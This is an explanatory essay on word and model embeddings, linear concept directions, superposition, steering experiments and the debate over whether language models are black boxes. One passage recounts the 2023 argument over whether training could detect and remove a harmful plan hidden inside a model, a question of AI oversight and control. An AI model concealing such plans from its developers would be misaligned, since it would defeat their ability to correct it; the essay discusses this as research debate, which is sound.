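# Readable embeddings and the black-box reputation of large language models

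## What an embedding is and what "black box" means

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write their answers by repeating this step. The program computes with numbers, so it first converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. These numbers are set during training rather than by hand, and people find patterns in them afterwards. For example, the list for "dog" is closer to the list for "cat" than to the list for "chair".

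The order in embeddings has started an argument about whether language models deserve their reputation as black boxes, systems whose workings nobody can follow even though anyone can see their output. Some researchers think this order shows that the reputation is badly exaggerated. Others answer that a person can describe a great many embeddings and still have no idea why a model gave a particular answer. They disagree partly because "embedding" and "black box" each have several meanings.

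### Words as points in a space

The idea of representing a word as a point in space is older than language models. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) trace it to the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues, who in 1957 described each word by three ratings: how pleasant it is, how intense an emotion it provokes and how much control it suggests. For example, "heartbreak" is (2.5, 5.7, 3.6) and "courageous" is (8.0, 5.5, 7.4). People can read these lists because each number rates a named quality.

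Modern embeddings get their numbers from text instead. They rest on an observation that linguists made in the 1950s, that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings, and the crudest way to exploit it is to count the neighbours. Jurafsky and Martin give counts from Wikipedia of how often some words turn up near others. Three of their columns make a space of three dimensions:

| | near "pie" | near "data" | near "computer" |
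|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| strawberry | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

The dot product compares two words by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. For "cherry" and "strawberry" it is 442 × 60 + 8 × 0 + 2 × 0 = 26,520. For "cherry" and "information" it is larger, 442 × 5 + 8 × 3,982 + 2 × 3,325 = 40,716, even though cherries are more like strawberries than like information. The dot product tends to be larger for long vectors, as Singh (2024) points out in *Natural Language Processing*, and the vector for "information" is long because its counts are large.

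Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. "Cherry" and "strawberry" now score 0.9998, "cherry" and "information" 0.018, and "digital" and "information" 0.996.

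The lists inside language models are longer than three numbers, and no one has labelled what each number represents. Quanta Magazine's *How 'Embeddings' Encode What Words Mean* gives 4,096 numbers per word for Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 for OpenAI's GPT-3. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University and Google DeepMind, told the magazine that the contents seem to be "a grab bag of stuff". So when researchers call an embedding readable, they usually mean that they can interpret the distances and directions between vectors, and seldom the individual numbers. The claim that models encode concepts as directions in the space is called the linear representation hypothesis.

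### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that alternates two kinds of computation, attention and feed-forward networks, over dozens of layers. A toy version with one layer and two dimensions is enough to show what each part does. Let the first dimension stand for water and the second for money, and let the text be "The river bank". (The numbers are invented, and rounded for print.)

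The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then looks up a fixed vector for each token, called a token embedding, in a table. For example, "The" might have the vector (0, 0), "river" might have (2, 0), and the ambiguous word "bank" might have (1, 1).

The next step, attention, is the only part of a transformer that moves information from one position in the text to another. Jurafsky and Martin first teach a simplified form, which takes the dot product of the vector at "bank" with every vector up to and including its own. Here the resulting scores are 0, 2 and 2. A function called softmax then raises the constant *e* to each score and divides by the total, producing positive weights that add up to 1, here 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47. The weighted sum of the three vectors is (1.40, 0.47). The layer adds this to the vector already at "bank", which becomes (2.40,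 1.47) and now leans towards water.

Real attention transforms the vectors before comparing them. Each attention head (a layer has several, running in parallel) multiplies them by three learned matrices to get a query for the current position, and a key and a value for every position it draws on. The score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each. The head then sums the values, using weights computed from the scores, and a fourth matrix returns the sum to the model's full width. The features that determine how much one position draws on another can therefore differ from the information that passes between them.

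After attention, the feed-forward network works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes the dot product of the current vector with a learned vector, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. (Newer models often use a smoother function for this last step.) The neuron then multiplies a second learned vector by the result and adds the product to the current vector. Suppose one neuron has (1, −1) for both learned vectors and a constant of zero. Its value at "bank" is 0.94, and the vector there becomes (3.34, 0.53). A second neuron with the signs reversed gets a negative result and adds nothing.

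Researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (Iyer, 2026) describes how every attention head and every neuron adds its own term to this sum, so the last vector at a position is exactly the token embedding plus a long list of additions. This is a good reason to hope that people can read a model piece by piece. But the terms depend on one another. The neuron's 0.94 came from what attention had added just before, and GPT-3 has 96 layers in which such dependences accumulate. The toy example also leaves out word order and a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

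The final step turns the last vector into word probabilities. The model takes the dot product of this vector with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary, then applies softmax to the scores. In many models, the output vectors are the same as the token embeddings. With three candidates, "flooded" at (1, 0), "lent" at (0, 1) and "of" at (0, 0), the scores are 3.34, 0.53 and 0, and softmax gives "flooded" a probability of 91 per cent.

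Nothing in that calculation requires the vector to be the last one, as the tutorial page *The logit lens* remarks. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist applied the output step to the vectors between layers and named the method the logit lens. Northeastern's *Week 1*, the opening page of a university course on interpretability, lists that post as foundational. In the toy, the lens gives this at "bank":

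| Stage | Vector | flooded | lent | of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | (1.00, 1.00) | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| After attention | (2.40, 1.47) | 67% | 26% | 6% |
| After the feed-forward network | (3.34, 0.53) | 91% | 5% | 3% |

Early layers of real models are harder to read this way. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says this is because the early vectors do not use the same coordinates as the output step. Its J-lens, published in 2026, is meant to correct for that. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the plain logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Both models are old and small, so these results do not show whether the same holds for models of today's size.

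### Three things called an embedding

When the same toy model processes "The savings bank", with "savings" at (0, 2), the vector at "bank" ends up at (0.53, 3.34). The token embedding of "bank" is (1, 1) in both cases, but the two resulting vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.31.

Vectors of this second kind, which the layers have changed according to the surrounding text, are called hidden vectors, though people often call them embeddings too. Jurafsky and Martin show why a model needs them with a chicken that "didn't cross the road because it was too tired", or, in a second version, "too wide". The table holds one vector for "it", but the word refers to the chicken in the first version and the road in the second, and only the last word shows which. A language model that works from left to right computes the hidden vector at "it" from the words up to that point. Those words are the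 same in both versions, so the vector is too, and it may carry something of both the chicken and the road. The hidden vectors can differ only from "tired" or "wide" onwards. Hidden vectors also drift away from the word they started from, because a model learns to predict the next token. In the upper layers, the vector at a position usually represents the token to come, so the vector at "bank" may have more to do with flooding than with banks.

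Search tools use another kind of embedding. A retrieval model turns a whole sentence or document into a single vector, and a program can then compare a question with a large collection by cosine similarity. A chatbot can write an answer without computing such a vector. AI Engineer's *Embeddings and Representation Learning* advises checking whether one of these vectors keeps the distinctions that a particular task needs, rather than asking whether it captures meaning in general.

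Evidence about one kind of embedding need not hold for the others. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, a teaching notebook, takes the token embedding of "small", adds the difference between "biggest" and "big", and finds that the entry with the highest dot product is "smallest". This regularity is real, but it is in the lookup table, before any layer runs, so it doesn't show what the layers do with the vectors. Similarly, a retrieval model that places paraphrases close together is doing what its developers trained it to do, and it would be rash to infer from this how a chatbot arrives at a medical diagnosis.

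### What people mean by a black box

In the simplest sense, a black box is something outsiders cannot open. Most people who use a leading model send text to a company's servers and get text back. Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI*, a policy submission, complains that the big American companies want to control access to models whose internals stay mysterious to users and experts alike. A company can end this kind of opacity by publishing the model's weights, the numbers set during training, as Meta did with Llama 3.

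A model with published weights can still be a black box in a second sense, because researchers can inspect all of it without being able to explain it. "We actually have the equivalent of every neuron instrumented inside these models", Boston University's Mark Crovella said in an AFP report that SpaceDaily carried in 2025. In that respect, researchers are far better off than people who study brains. But the blog Astral Codex Ten describes language models as "grown, not built" and says that nobody really knows how the finished system works. Trott, who writes about language models for a general audience, says that having every weight may be necessary for understanding but is not sufficient. No one can tell how any of the numbers, taken out of context, relates to behaviour. He takes understanding to mean knowing how a system behaves in different contexts and how its components produce that behaviour.

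There is a further possibility, in which people understand many of the parts and not what the parts do together.

Confusing these senses has consequences outside research. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a House of Lords inquiry that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. Trott thought the claim was far too strong, and he quoted Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, who called it "massively against the scientific consensus". Open-source release does solve the problem of access, but the firm's claim was about the logic behind a model's conclusions.

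A more careful dispute over the same words took place in 2023. That September Nora Belrose, head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, published *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay against a moratorium on AI research. In what she called the white box argument, she wrote that human brains are black boxes because scientists can record from only a tiny fraction of their 86 billion neurons and cannot adjust the connections at will. By contrast, she wrote, people have "full read-write access" to the internals of an artificial network. Backpropagation calculates which way to change each weight to improve the model's score on any criterion the developers choose. Gradient descent then moves all the weights a small step in those directions, and the process repeats. Belrose argued that a harmful plan inside a model could hardly escape this process, since the algorithm would also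 adjust whatever computation produced the plan. She and Quintin Pope made the case again later that year in *AI is easy to control*.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long pessimistic about AI risk, replied that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them. He agreed that having them was a reason for hope, but thought interpretability research was moving too slowly to justify much of it. Pope answered that Soares had missed the point. The argument was that an optimiser with access to a system's internals controls it better than one without, even if the person running the optimiser has no idea how the system works, so it had almost nothing to do with interpretability.

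Both could be right, because they were talking about different properties. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, had already pressed Belrose on this. He argued that a sealed box with many knobs on the outside is easy to adjust but still a black box, while an old thermostat with a broken dial is impossible to adjust but easy to understand in half a minute. Belrose held that the ability to train the network was a large part of what she meant by the term, and that training was good enough for alignment. She regarded her own interpretability work as a bonus. In December, in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes proposed that everybody stop using both phrases and agree on two facts. The first is that people can view every weight and activation of a language model and run gradient descent on it, which they cannot do with a mouse or a human. The second is that if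 a model reliably outputs "apple" after some prompt, explaining satisfactorily why it did not output "banana" might take decades of work, far longer than an aircraft designer would need to explain why a plane pitches left in thin air.

Belrose and Pope's argument doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the vectors. Readable vectors also don't give researchers access to a model, since they need to get at the hidden vectors before they can find any structure in them. Readable vectors could make a difference to Byrnes's apple, but only if a person could say what a part of the model encodes or does well enough to predict it on new cases. The question is which sense of "black box", if any, readable structure removes. That depends on whether it lets people with access understand the parts they can read, and whether understanding those parts explains what the whole model does.

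## The case that embeddings are readable

People who think embeddings make language models much less opaque can cite both theory and experiments. For the simplest embeddings, researchers can calculate from word counts in text which differences between vectors will be parallel. The theory for language models is less complete, but it gives reasons to expect that some directions represent concepts. Experimenters have found such directions and changed a model's output by moving vectors along them.

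### Where "king" and "queen" get their vectors

In 2013 a team at Google introduced word2vec, a program that learns a vector for every word by predicting which words appear near it. Its skip-gram version goes through a long text word by word, adjusting the vectors to predict the words up to ten places to either side. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the vectors support a kind of arithmetic. Earlier research had subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", added the vector for "woman", and found that the closest word to the result was "queen".

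The team wrote 19,544 questions of this form about capitals, currencies, plurals, past tenses and other relations. An answer counted only if the closest word was exactly right, so synonyms were marked wrong. Skip-gram vectors with 640 dimensions, trained on a vocabulary of 82,000 words, answered 55 per cent of the questions about meaning and 59 per cent of those about grammar. Vectors from an older kind of neural network answered 9 and 36 per cent. In a follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), the vector for "Madrid" minus the vector for "Spain" plus the vector for "France" is closest to the vector for "Paris".

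In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg worked out what word2vec computes. The program keeps two vectors for each word, one for when it is the middle word and one for when it is a neighbour, or context. It trains on real pairs from the text, and for each real pair it makes *k* fake ones by drawing the context word at random. It estimates the probability that a pair is real as 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the dot product of the two vectors. Training raises x for real pairs and lowers it for fake ones.

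Suppose "king" and "throne" occur together R times in the text and the random draws produce the same pair F times. The two pressures balance where e^x = R/F. F is *k* times C, the number of times the pair would occur by chance, so x = log(R/C) − log *k*. Linguists already called the first term pointwise mutual information (PMI). It measures how much more often two words occur together than they would if they were unrelated.

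Word2vec therefore approximately factorises a large table, with a row for each word, a column for each context and PMI minus log *k* in each cell. It learns short vectors whose dot products approximate the cells. The match is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to vary freely, and nobody uses that many. On Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of about 190,000 words, Levy and Goldberg found that word2vec ended 6 to 7.4 per cent away from the best possible value of its training objective with 1,000 dimensions, and up to 39 per cent away with 100.

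An example with invented numbers shows how the arithmetic follows. Each row gives the shares of a word's neighbours that are "he", "she" and "throne", except the top row, which gives those shares for words in general.

| | "he" | "she" | "throne" |
|---|---|---|---|
| any word | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| man | 2% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| woman | 0.5% | 2% | 0.01% |
| king | 4% | 1% | 0.64% |
| queen | 1% | 4% | 0.64% |

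Dividing each cell by the top row and taking the logarithm (to base 2 here, for round numbers) gives the PMI. "Man" becomes (1, −1, 0), "woman" (−1, 1, 0), "king" (2, 0, 6) and "queen" (0, 2, 6). King minus man plus woman is (2 − 1 − 1, 0 + 1 + 1, 6 − 0 + 0), or (0, 2, 6), which is "queen".

The sum works because "he" is four times as common near "king" as near "queen", and four times as common near "man" as near "woman". The two ratios also match for "she", at a quarter, and for "throne", at one. Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences. In general, two pairs of words differ by the same vector if their ratios match in every context. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) points out that the log *k* cancels when one vector is subtracted and another added.

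These four rows also fit into two dimensions. Let "man" be (1, 0), "woman" (−1, 0), "king" (1, 1) and "queen" (−1, 1), and let the contexts "he", "she" and "throne" be (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 6). The dot product of each word and context then equals their PMI. For example, "king" and "throne" give 1 × 0 + 1 × 6 = 6. The first number in each word's vector looks like gender and the second looks like royalty. But we could rotate or stretch all the word vectors and compensate in the context vectors without changing any dot product. The individual numbers would lose their meaning, but king minus man plus woman would still equal queen. Researchers therefore usually interpret directions rather than single numbers.

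In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) propose a reason, taken from psychology, why real text would have matching ratios. They treat a word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and assume that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. Independent effects multiply in the probabilities, so they add in the logarithms. In this model, analogies hold exactly, however strong or weak each attribute is, and a table built from a few attributes needs only a few dimensions.

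The model also explains why analogies in real embeddings survive even when researchers delete every co-occurrence of "king" with "queen", "man" with "woman" and so on from the text. The gender direction depends on the whole vocabulary, so losing those few pairs hardly changes it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of derivation to other shapes. It proves that if how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, their embeddings must form a circle, and large language models match the prediction.

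Trained word vectors follow the theory of linear analogies only loosely. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) derives the exact co-occurrence statistics that a perfect analogy requires. Its prediction has a moderate correlation, above 0.50, with trained skip-gram vectors.

### Leaving out the input words

The arithmetic is less impressive than it looks, because in most tests the program is not allowed to answer with any of the three words in the question. Mikolov and colleagues stated this rule in parentheses in 2013. Without it, the closest word is usually one of the three, most often the one the sum started from, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" tends to give "king".

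Linzen's *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) compares the usual method with baselines that ignore or misuse the difference between the words. One baseline ignores "man" and "woman" and returns the nearest neighbour of "king". Another subtracts the difference from "king" instead of adding it. If such a baseline gets a question right, the usual method's correct answer to that question is not evidence that the embedding has a direction for gender.

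Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated the parts of the score. Take the question "France is to Paris as China is to what?" Ignoring lengths, the score of "Beijing" is the sum of three dot products:

- "China" with "Beijing"
- the France-to-Paris difference with the China-to-Beijing difference
- the France-to-Paris difference with "China"

Only the dot product of the two differences measures whether they are parallel. The researchers tested 40 relations, with 50 word pairs each, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They found that similarity between the words of a pair, such as "China" and "Beijing", contributed most. The parallel part was almost always smaller, though it was positive for every relation.

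Parallel differences could still mean little, because if all countries sit in one region of the space and all capitals in another, every arrow from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, even the one from France to Beijing. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared true pairs with shuffled ones. Their score is 0.5 if the true differences are no more parallel than the shuffled ones and 1 if the two groups separate perfectly. In several standard embeddings, the true differences were more parallel. The researchers concluded that the usual test is flawed but the regularities are real.

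Analogy scores depend heavily on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 75 per cent for the GloVe embeddings on one set of analogies and less than 30 per cent on a larger set. Defenders of readable embeddings should therefore give up the claim that vector arithmetic reliably finds the right word. They can keep the narrower claim that matched pairs of words differ in more similar directions than mismatched pairs, which the derivation from word counts supports.

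### Directions inside a language model

Word2vec is little more than a lookup table, and the discussion so far has not covered a transformer's layers. But a language model's output step also uses dot products, between the last hidden vector and each word's output vector. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the factorisation analysis to this setting, where concepts appear as principal components of the training data's statistics (the directions along which those statistics vary most).

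Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which a network represents all its features as directions, from a weak version, on which it represents some of them that way. The strong version already has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which are represented in a circle. The weak version survives these counterexamples but is hard to refute, since failing to find a direction for one concept doesn't show that other concepts lack one.

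*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) makes the hypothesis precise for concepts that can be expressed as pairs of words. In the paper, a concept is anything that can change while everything else stays the same, as gender does between "king" and "queen", or language between "king" and the French "roi". A concept has a linear representation on the output side if, for every pair of words that differ only in that concept, the difference between their output vectors points in the same direction, g.

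Softmax makes g a probe, a simple formula for reading a property from a hidden vector. If h is the last hidden vector, the logarithm of the odds of "queen" over "king" is the dot product of h with the difference between the two words' output vectors. That difference is a multiple of g, so the log-odds are a multiple of h · g. The log-odds of "woman" over "man" are also a multiple of h · g, though a different one.

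On the input side, the pairs are texts rather than words, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". If the hidden vectors of all such pairs differ in one direction, v, then adding v to a hidden vector raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "roi" over "king". Changing a hidden vector to see whether the output changes as predicted is an intervention, which researchers call steering when they do it to control a model.

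The directions g and v may differ. As with word2vec, one can stretch the output vectors and undo the change in the hidden vectors without affecting any probabilities. But stretching changes the cosines between output vectors, so training alone doesn't give those cosines a fixed meaning. Park and colleagues replaced the ordinary cosine with a measure under which concepts that vary independently, like gender and language, are perpendicular. Given some assumptions, one such measure multiplies one vector by the inverse of C and then takes the dot product with the other. C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, a table of how their entries vary together across the vocabulary. With this measure, g corresponds to v, which equals the inverse of C times g. Researchers can therefore build a steering vector from pairs of words, without finding pairs of texts that differ in only one respect.

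They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the words in all the pairs except one, then checked whether the difference in the remaining pair pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, all but the relation between a thing and its part, pairs aligned with the average far better than random pairs of words did. The French-to-Spanish direction, built from single words, also separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not.

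Steering also worked. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding a small amount of the gender direction changed it to "Queen", and adding a little more changed it to "queen". At the highest strength, "king" was no longer among the five most likely next words.

For these concepts, a direction that a person identified from a list of word pairs both predicted and controlled what the model would write next. But these results and the theorems concern the last hidden vector, just before the output step. Lee and colleagues stress that the theorems give no guarantee about earlier layers.

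### Why a model would use directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) that learning to predict the next word is enough to produce directions. In their mathematical model, yes-or-no concepts determine both the text so far and the next word. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" establishes that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open.

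Part of the explanation resembles the word2vec derivation. If a model has learned the right odds for a concept in a set of contexts, and these odds do not depend on other concepts, then the corresponding differences between output vectors are parallel, at least in the part of the space that those contexts cover. Concepts in real text are rarely this independent.

The other part depends on gradient descent. When the text does settle a concept, the model should give words with the wrong value a probability of almost zero. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training can always improve the score a little by pushing the right and wrong words further apart. As this continues, gradient descent is known to move towards the direction that separates the two cases by the widest margin. All the word pairs for a concept pose the same separation problem, so their differences turn towards the same direction.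 For a simplified version of the task that isolates a single concept, Jiang and colleagues proved that the cosine between these differences approaches 1 as training goes on.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences between output vectors for the same concept had average cosines between 0.97 and 0.997. In LLaMA-2, the hidden-vector difference between French and Spanish texts also aligned better with the matching word pairs than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations. The researchers attribute the lower cosines to the complexity of language and suggest that some concepts may need more than one dimension.

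*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) attributes linear interpretability to the design of the transformer. The output step reads the residual stream with dot products, and the attention matrices that carry information between positions are also linear. If such a component reads a feature by taking the dot product of the hidden vector with some vector w, only the part of the hidden vector along w affects the reading. So every text that expresses the feature must show it along w, whatever else the text is about.

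This theorem nearly restates its premise, since it covers only features that a linear component can read. The accompanying experiment is more informative. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 97 as hours do after 12. They replaced the usual output step with a small nonlinear network. The model solved about 95 per cent of problems held back from training, but a linear probe reading the same hidden vectors got only about 20 per cent, so a transformer can evidently do without linear structure when no later component requires it. In some runs the vectors for the numbers formed a circle anyway, and there the linear probe succeeded.

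Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, say that linear structure does not depend on the choice of architecture. But their mathematical model ends in softmax over dot products, the feature that Saurez and colleagues removed, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Training and the output step may well both be necessary for linear structure.

If the account is right, a word should provide the direction for its concept. In Llama 3 8B, Saurez and colleagues compared the vector for "France" with vectors for descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". The name's vector was closer to descriptions of its own country than to descriptions of others in 91.5 per cent of attention heads. The figures for animals, cartoon characters and emotions ranged from 86.0 to 97.6 per cent.

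### How many concepts fit

A model with 4,096 dimensions can have only 4,096 directions that are all exactly perpendicular, and it must surely represent more concepts than that. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model stores extra concepts along directions that are nearly perpendicular. High-dimensional spaces contain vastly more of these directions than intuition suggests.

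Two random directions in a space of *d* dimensions can be rotated together until one lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is then the first entry of the other's unit vector. The squares of that vector's *d* entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/*d*. The cosine therefore averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. For 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

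A cosine of 0.15, which corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees, is more than nine standard deviations from the mean for two random directions. The chance that two random directions are that close, or that close to being opposite, is below one in 10^21. If we add random directions one by one and discard any that comes too close to an earlier one, a new direction has less than a one-in-ten chance of being discarded even with 10^20 already in place. The technologist Eric Drexler gives the same figure in *LLMs and Beyond*, more than 10^20 vectors with no two above a cosine of 0.15.

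Reading concepts out of an embedding is harder than fitting them in. Suppose 100 concepts are active at once, with equal strength and random directions. The dot product with the direction for "cat" then includes a small error from each of the other concepts, typically about 1/64 in size. These errors mostly cancel, and typically add up to about √100/64, or 0.16, against a true signal of 1. If they all had the same sign, they would add up to about 1.6, which is more than the signal.

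Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many dimensions are enough to rule out such failures for every combination of concepts. Let *m* be the number of concepts the model stores and *k* the largest number active at once. If the model may use any method to recover the concepts, a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough, by a classical result. If it has to read each concept with a single dot product, a number proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough, and it needs nearly that many. Doubling the number of active concepts roughly doubles the dimensions in the first case and quadruples them in the second. Adding a constant to the dot product and applying a nonlinear function, as a neuron does, doesn't reduce the number much.

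The number of stored concepts enters these formulas only through its logarithm, so the space can hold exponentially many concepts even with linear reading, provided that few are active at a time. Garg and colleagues also show that the directions of two concepts need not be perpendicular, as long as the direction along which the model writes one concept is nearly perpendicular to the direction along which it reads the other. The vectors for "cat" and "happy" can therefore have a high cosine similarity while the model still distinguishes them perfectly.

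These results remove the objection that a few thousand numbers could never, even in principle, hold all the concepts a model needs. Experiments are needed to determine whether training actually fills the space this way.

### Reading a hierarchy from the middle layers

In one of the most detailed recent experiments, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied facts that form a tree, such as Osaka being in Japan, which is in Eastern Asia, which is in Asia. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* covers five such trees in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Unlike the theorems about the last layer, it examines hidden vectors in the middle of the model, and it includes names that take up several tokens.

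Their method starts with a phrase like "Osaka is part of". The model has a hidden vector for "Osaka" in one layer and produces a vector for "Japan" in a later one. The researchers approximated the computation between the two with a single matrix, calculated from how small changes in the first vector affect the second. They then applied the matrix in reverse, from "Japan" to the earlier layer, to get a direction for "part of Japan". They used a separate matrix for each level of each tree.

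To find out where the model places a city, they took the dot product of its hidden vector with the direction for every candidate parent and chose the highest. They fitted the matrices for places on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, so memorising the examples would not have helped. They also left out facts that the model itself got wrong in a multiple-choice test. For the intervention, they subtracted the direction of the true parent from the hidden vectors at every layer and added that of a false one. This counted as a success if the model then gave the false parent a higher probability than the true one. For Llama 3.1 8B the results were:

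| | Places | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct parent, fitted matrix | 68% | 52% | 89% | 93% | 72% |
| Correct parent, standard linear classifier | 55% | 36% | 63% | 72% | 55% |
| Successful intervention, fitted matrix | 67% | 35% | 65% | 57% | 57% |
| Successful intervention, standard linear classifier | 58% | 20% | 32% | 35% | 28% |

The classifier did worse even though the researchers let it train on some of the test data, which it needed to predict parents that were missing from its original training data. Some of the fitted matrix's errors are easy to understand. It placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but still in Eastern Asia, and it correctly classed the dolphin as a cetacean but then as a fish. One intervention changed the baseball player Hank Aaron's sport to football, but another failed to change LeBron James's sport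 to tennis.

The information was concentrated. Scores peaked when the researchers limited the matrices to about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose hidden vectors have 3,000 to 5,000. The subspaces also differed by domain. A matrix fitted on one tree could still be used to read off parents in another fairly well, but interventions with it worked much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. Evidently, different directions influence the model's answers about cities and about athletes.

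Yet the arrangement within these subspaces is similar. Members of the same branch cluster together, and within a branch the vectors often spread out by level. Sakata and colleagues compared the trees using a measure of the overall shape of a cloud of points, which doesn't require matching up the trees' members. A smaller distance means the shapes are more alike. The distances between trees were typically between 0.3 and 2.5, compared with around 4.3 between a tree and nouns from ordinary text, such as film reviews.

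Results were weaker for the largest model, Qwen3 14B. On the facts that all four models knew, the researchers could read the right parent of an organism from it 80 per cent of the time, but interventions succeeded only 12 per cent of the time. They suggest that this model may not linearly encode the information that determines its answer. Interventions on research topics did poorly in every model, with scores between 12 and 19 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that a person can read structured knowledge from the middle of a model, but weaker evidence that the model uses the same directions to answer.

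### The argument from readable vectors to readable models

Defenders can combine these findings into an argument that language models are far less of a black box than people say:

1. Training turns regularities in text into geometry. For word2vec this is close to a theorem, and Jiang and colleagues give a partial proof for the last layer of a language model.
2. Many of those regularities are concepts that people already have, because people wrote the text. Gender, number, language and nationality all showed up as directions without anyone labelling them for the model.
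3. The model's own components read the residual stream with dot products. A concept that lies along a direction is therefore in a form that later layers can use, and a person who reads it with a dot product is doing what those layers do.
4. The space has room for many more concepts than it has dimensions, so nothing forces the model to fall back on a code that people could not read.
5. Moving a hidden vector along a concept's direction often changes the output as the concept would predict, which would be a strange coincidence if the direction were only in the eye of the observer.

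Proponents of this view infer from this evidence that the vectors passing between layers are largely sums of directions, each representing a concept with a name. If so, someone who knew the directions could follow a model's intermediate states much as a programmer follows the variables of a running program.

The premises support this conclusion to different degrees. The mathematics is strongest for the lookup table and the last layer, but most of the model lies between them. The fifth premise holds for most of LLaMA-2's word pairs but only some of the time for Sakata and colleagues' trees. The inference also assumes that the directions people can name account for most of what the layers pass on, which none of the five premises establishes. The success rate of 26 out of 27 concepts is high, but the researchers chose those concepts themselves.

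## The case that readable embeddings leave the model opaque

Someone can accept almost all of the case for readable embeddings and still call language models black boxes. Suppose researchers found a named direction for every concept in every layer. They would know what the model had worked out at each stage, but perhaps not how it got from one stage to the next. The argument has three premises:

1. An explanation of a model has to cover the whole function from input to output.
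2. Readable vectors describe the model's states, and not the steps between them.
3. Those steps may have no description short enough for a person to use.

If all three are true, even a complete dictionary of directions would leave the model unexplained.

### Knowing the parts and following the whole

Covering the whole function is only one of the standards people apply to explanations. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three kinds of transparency, which he treats as the opposite of being a black box:

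- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the parameters and work through the entire calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In a medical decision tree, for example, one branch might stand for patients with high blood pressure.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, such as that it will arrive at a single solution.

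No large language model is simulatable. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and uses nearly all of them for every token, so someone doing one multiplication a second would need about 5,500 years to process a single token by hand. But linear models with enough inputs, long lists of rules and deep decision trees aren't simulatable either. Lipton says any of these can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. Simulatability therefore seems too strict a standard. An accountant can understand a payroll program without being able to redo its calculations for 10,000 employees.

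Decomposability is more realistic, and readable embeddings provide some of it. They explain the calculation's intermediate values, but not its parameters or operations. Even a model whose every part can be explained may be hard to follow. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) says that such a model becomes simulatable only if it is also self-contained enough for a person to reason about it as a whole.

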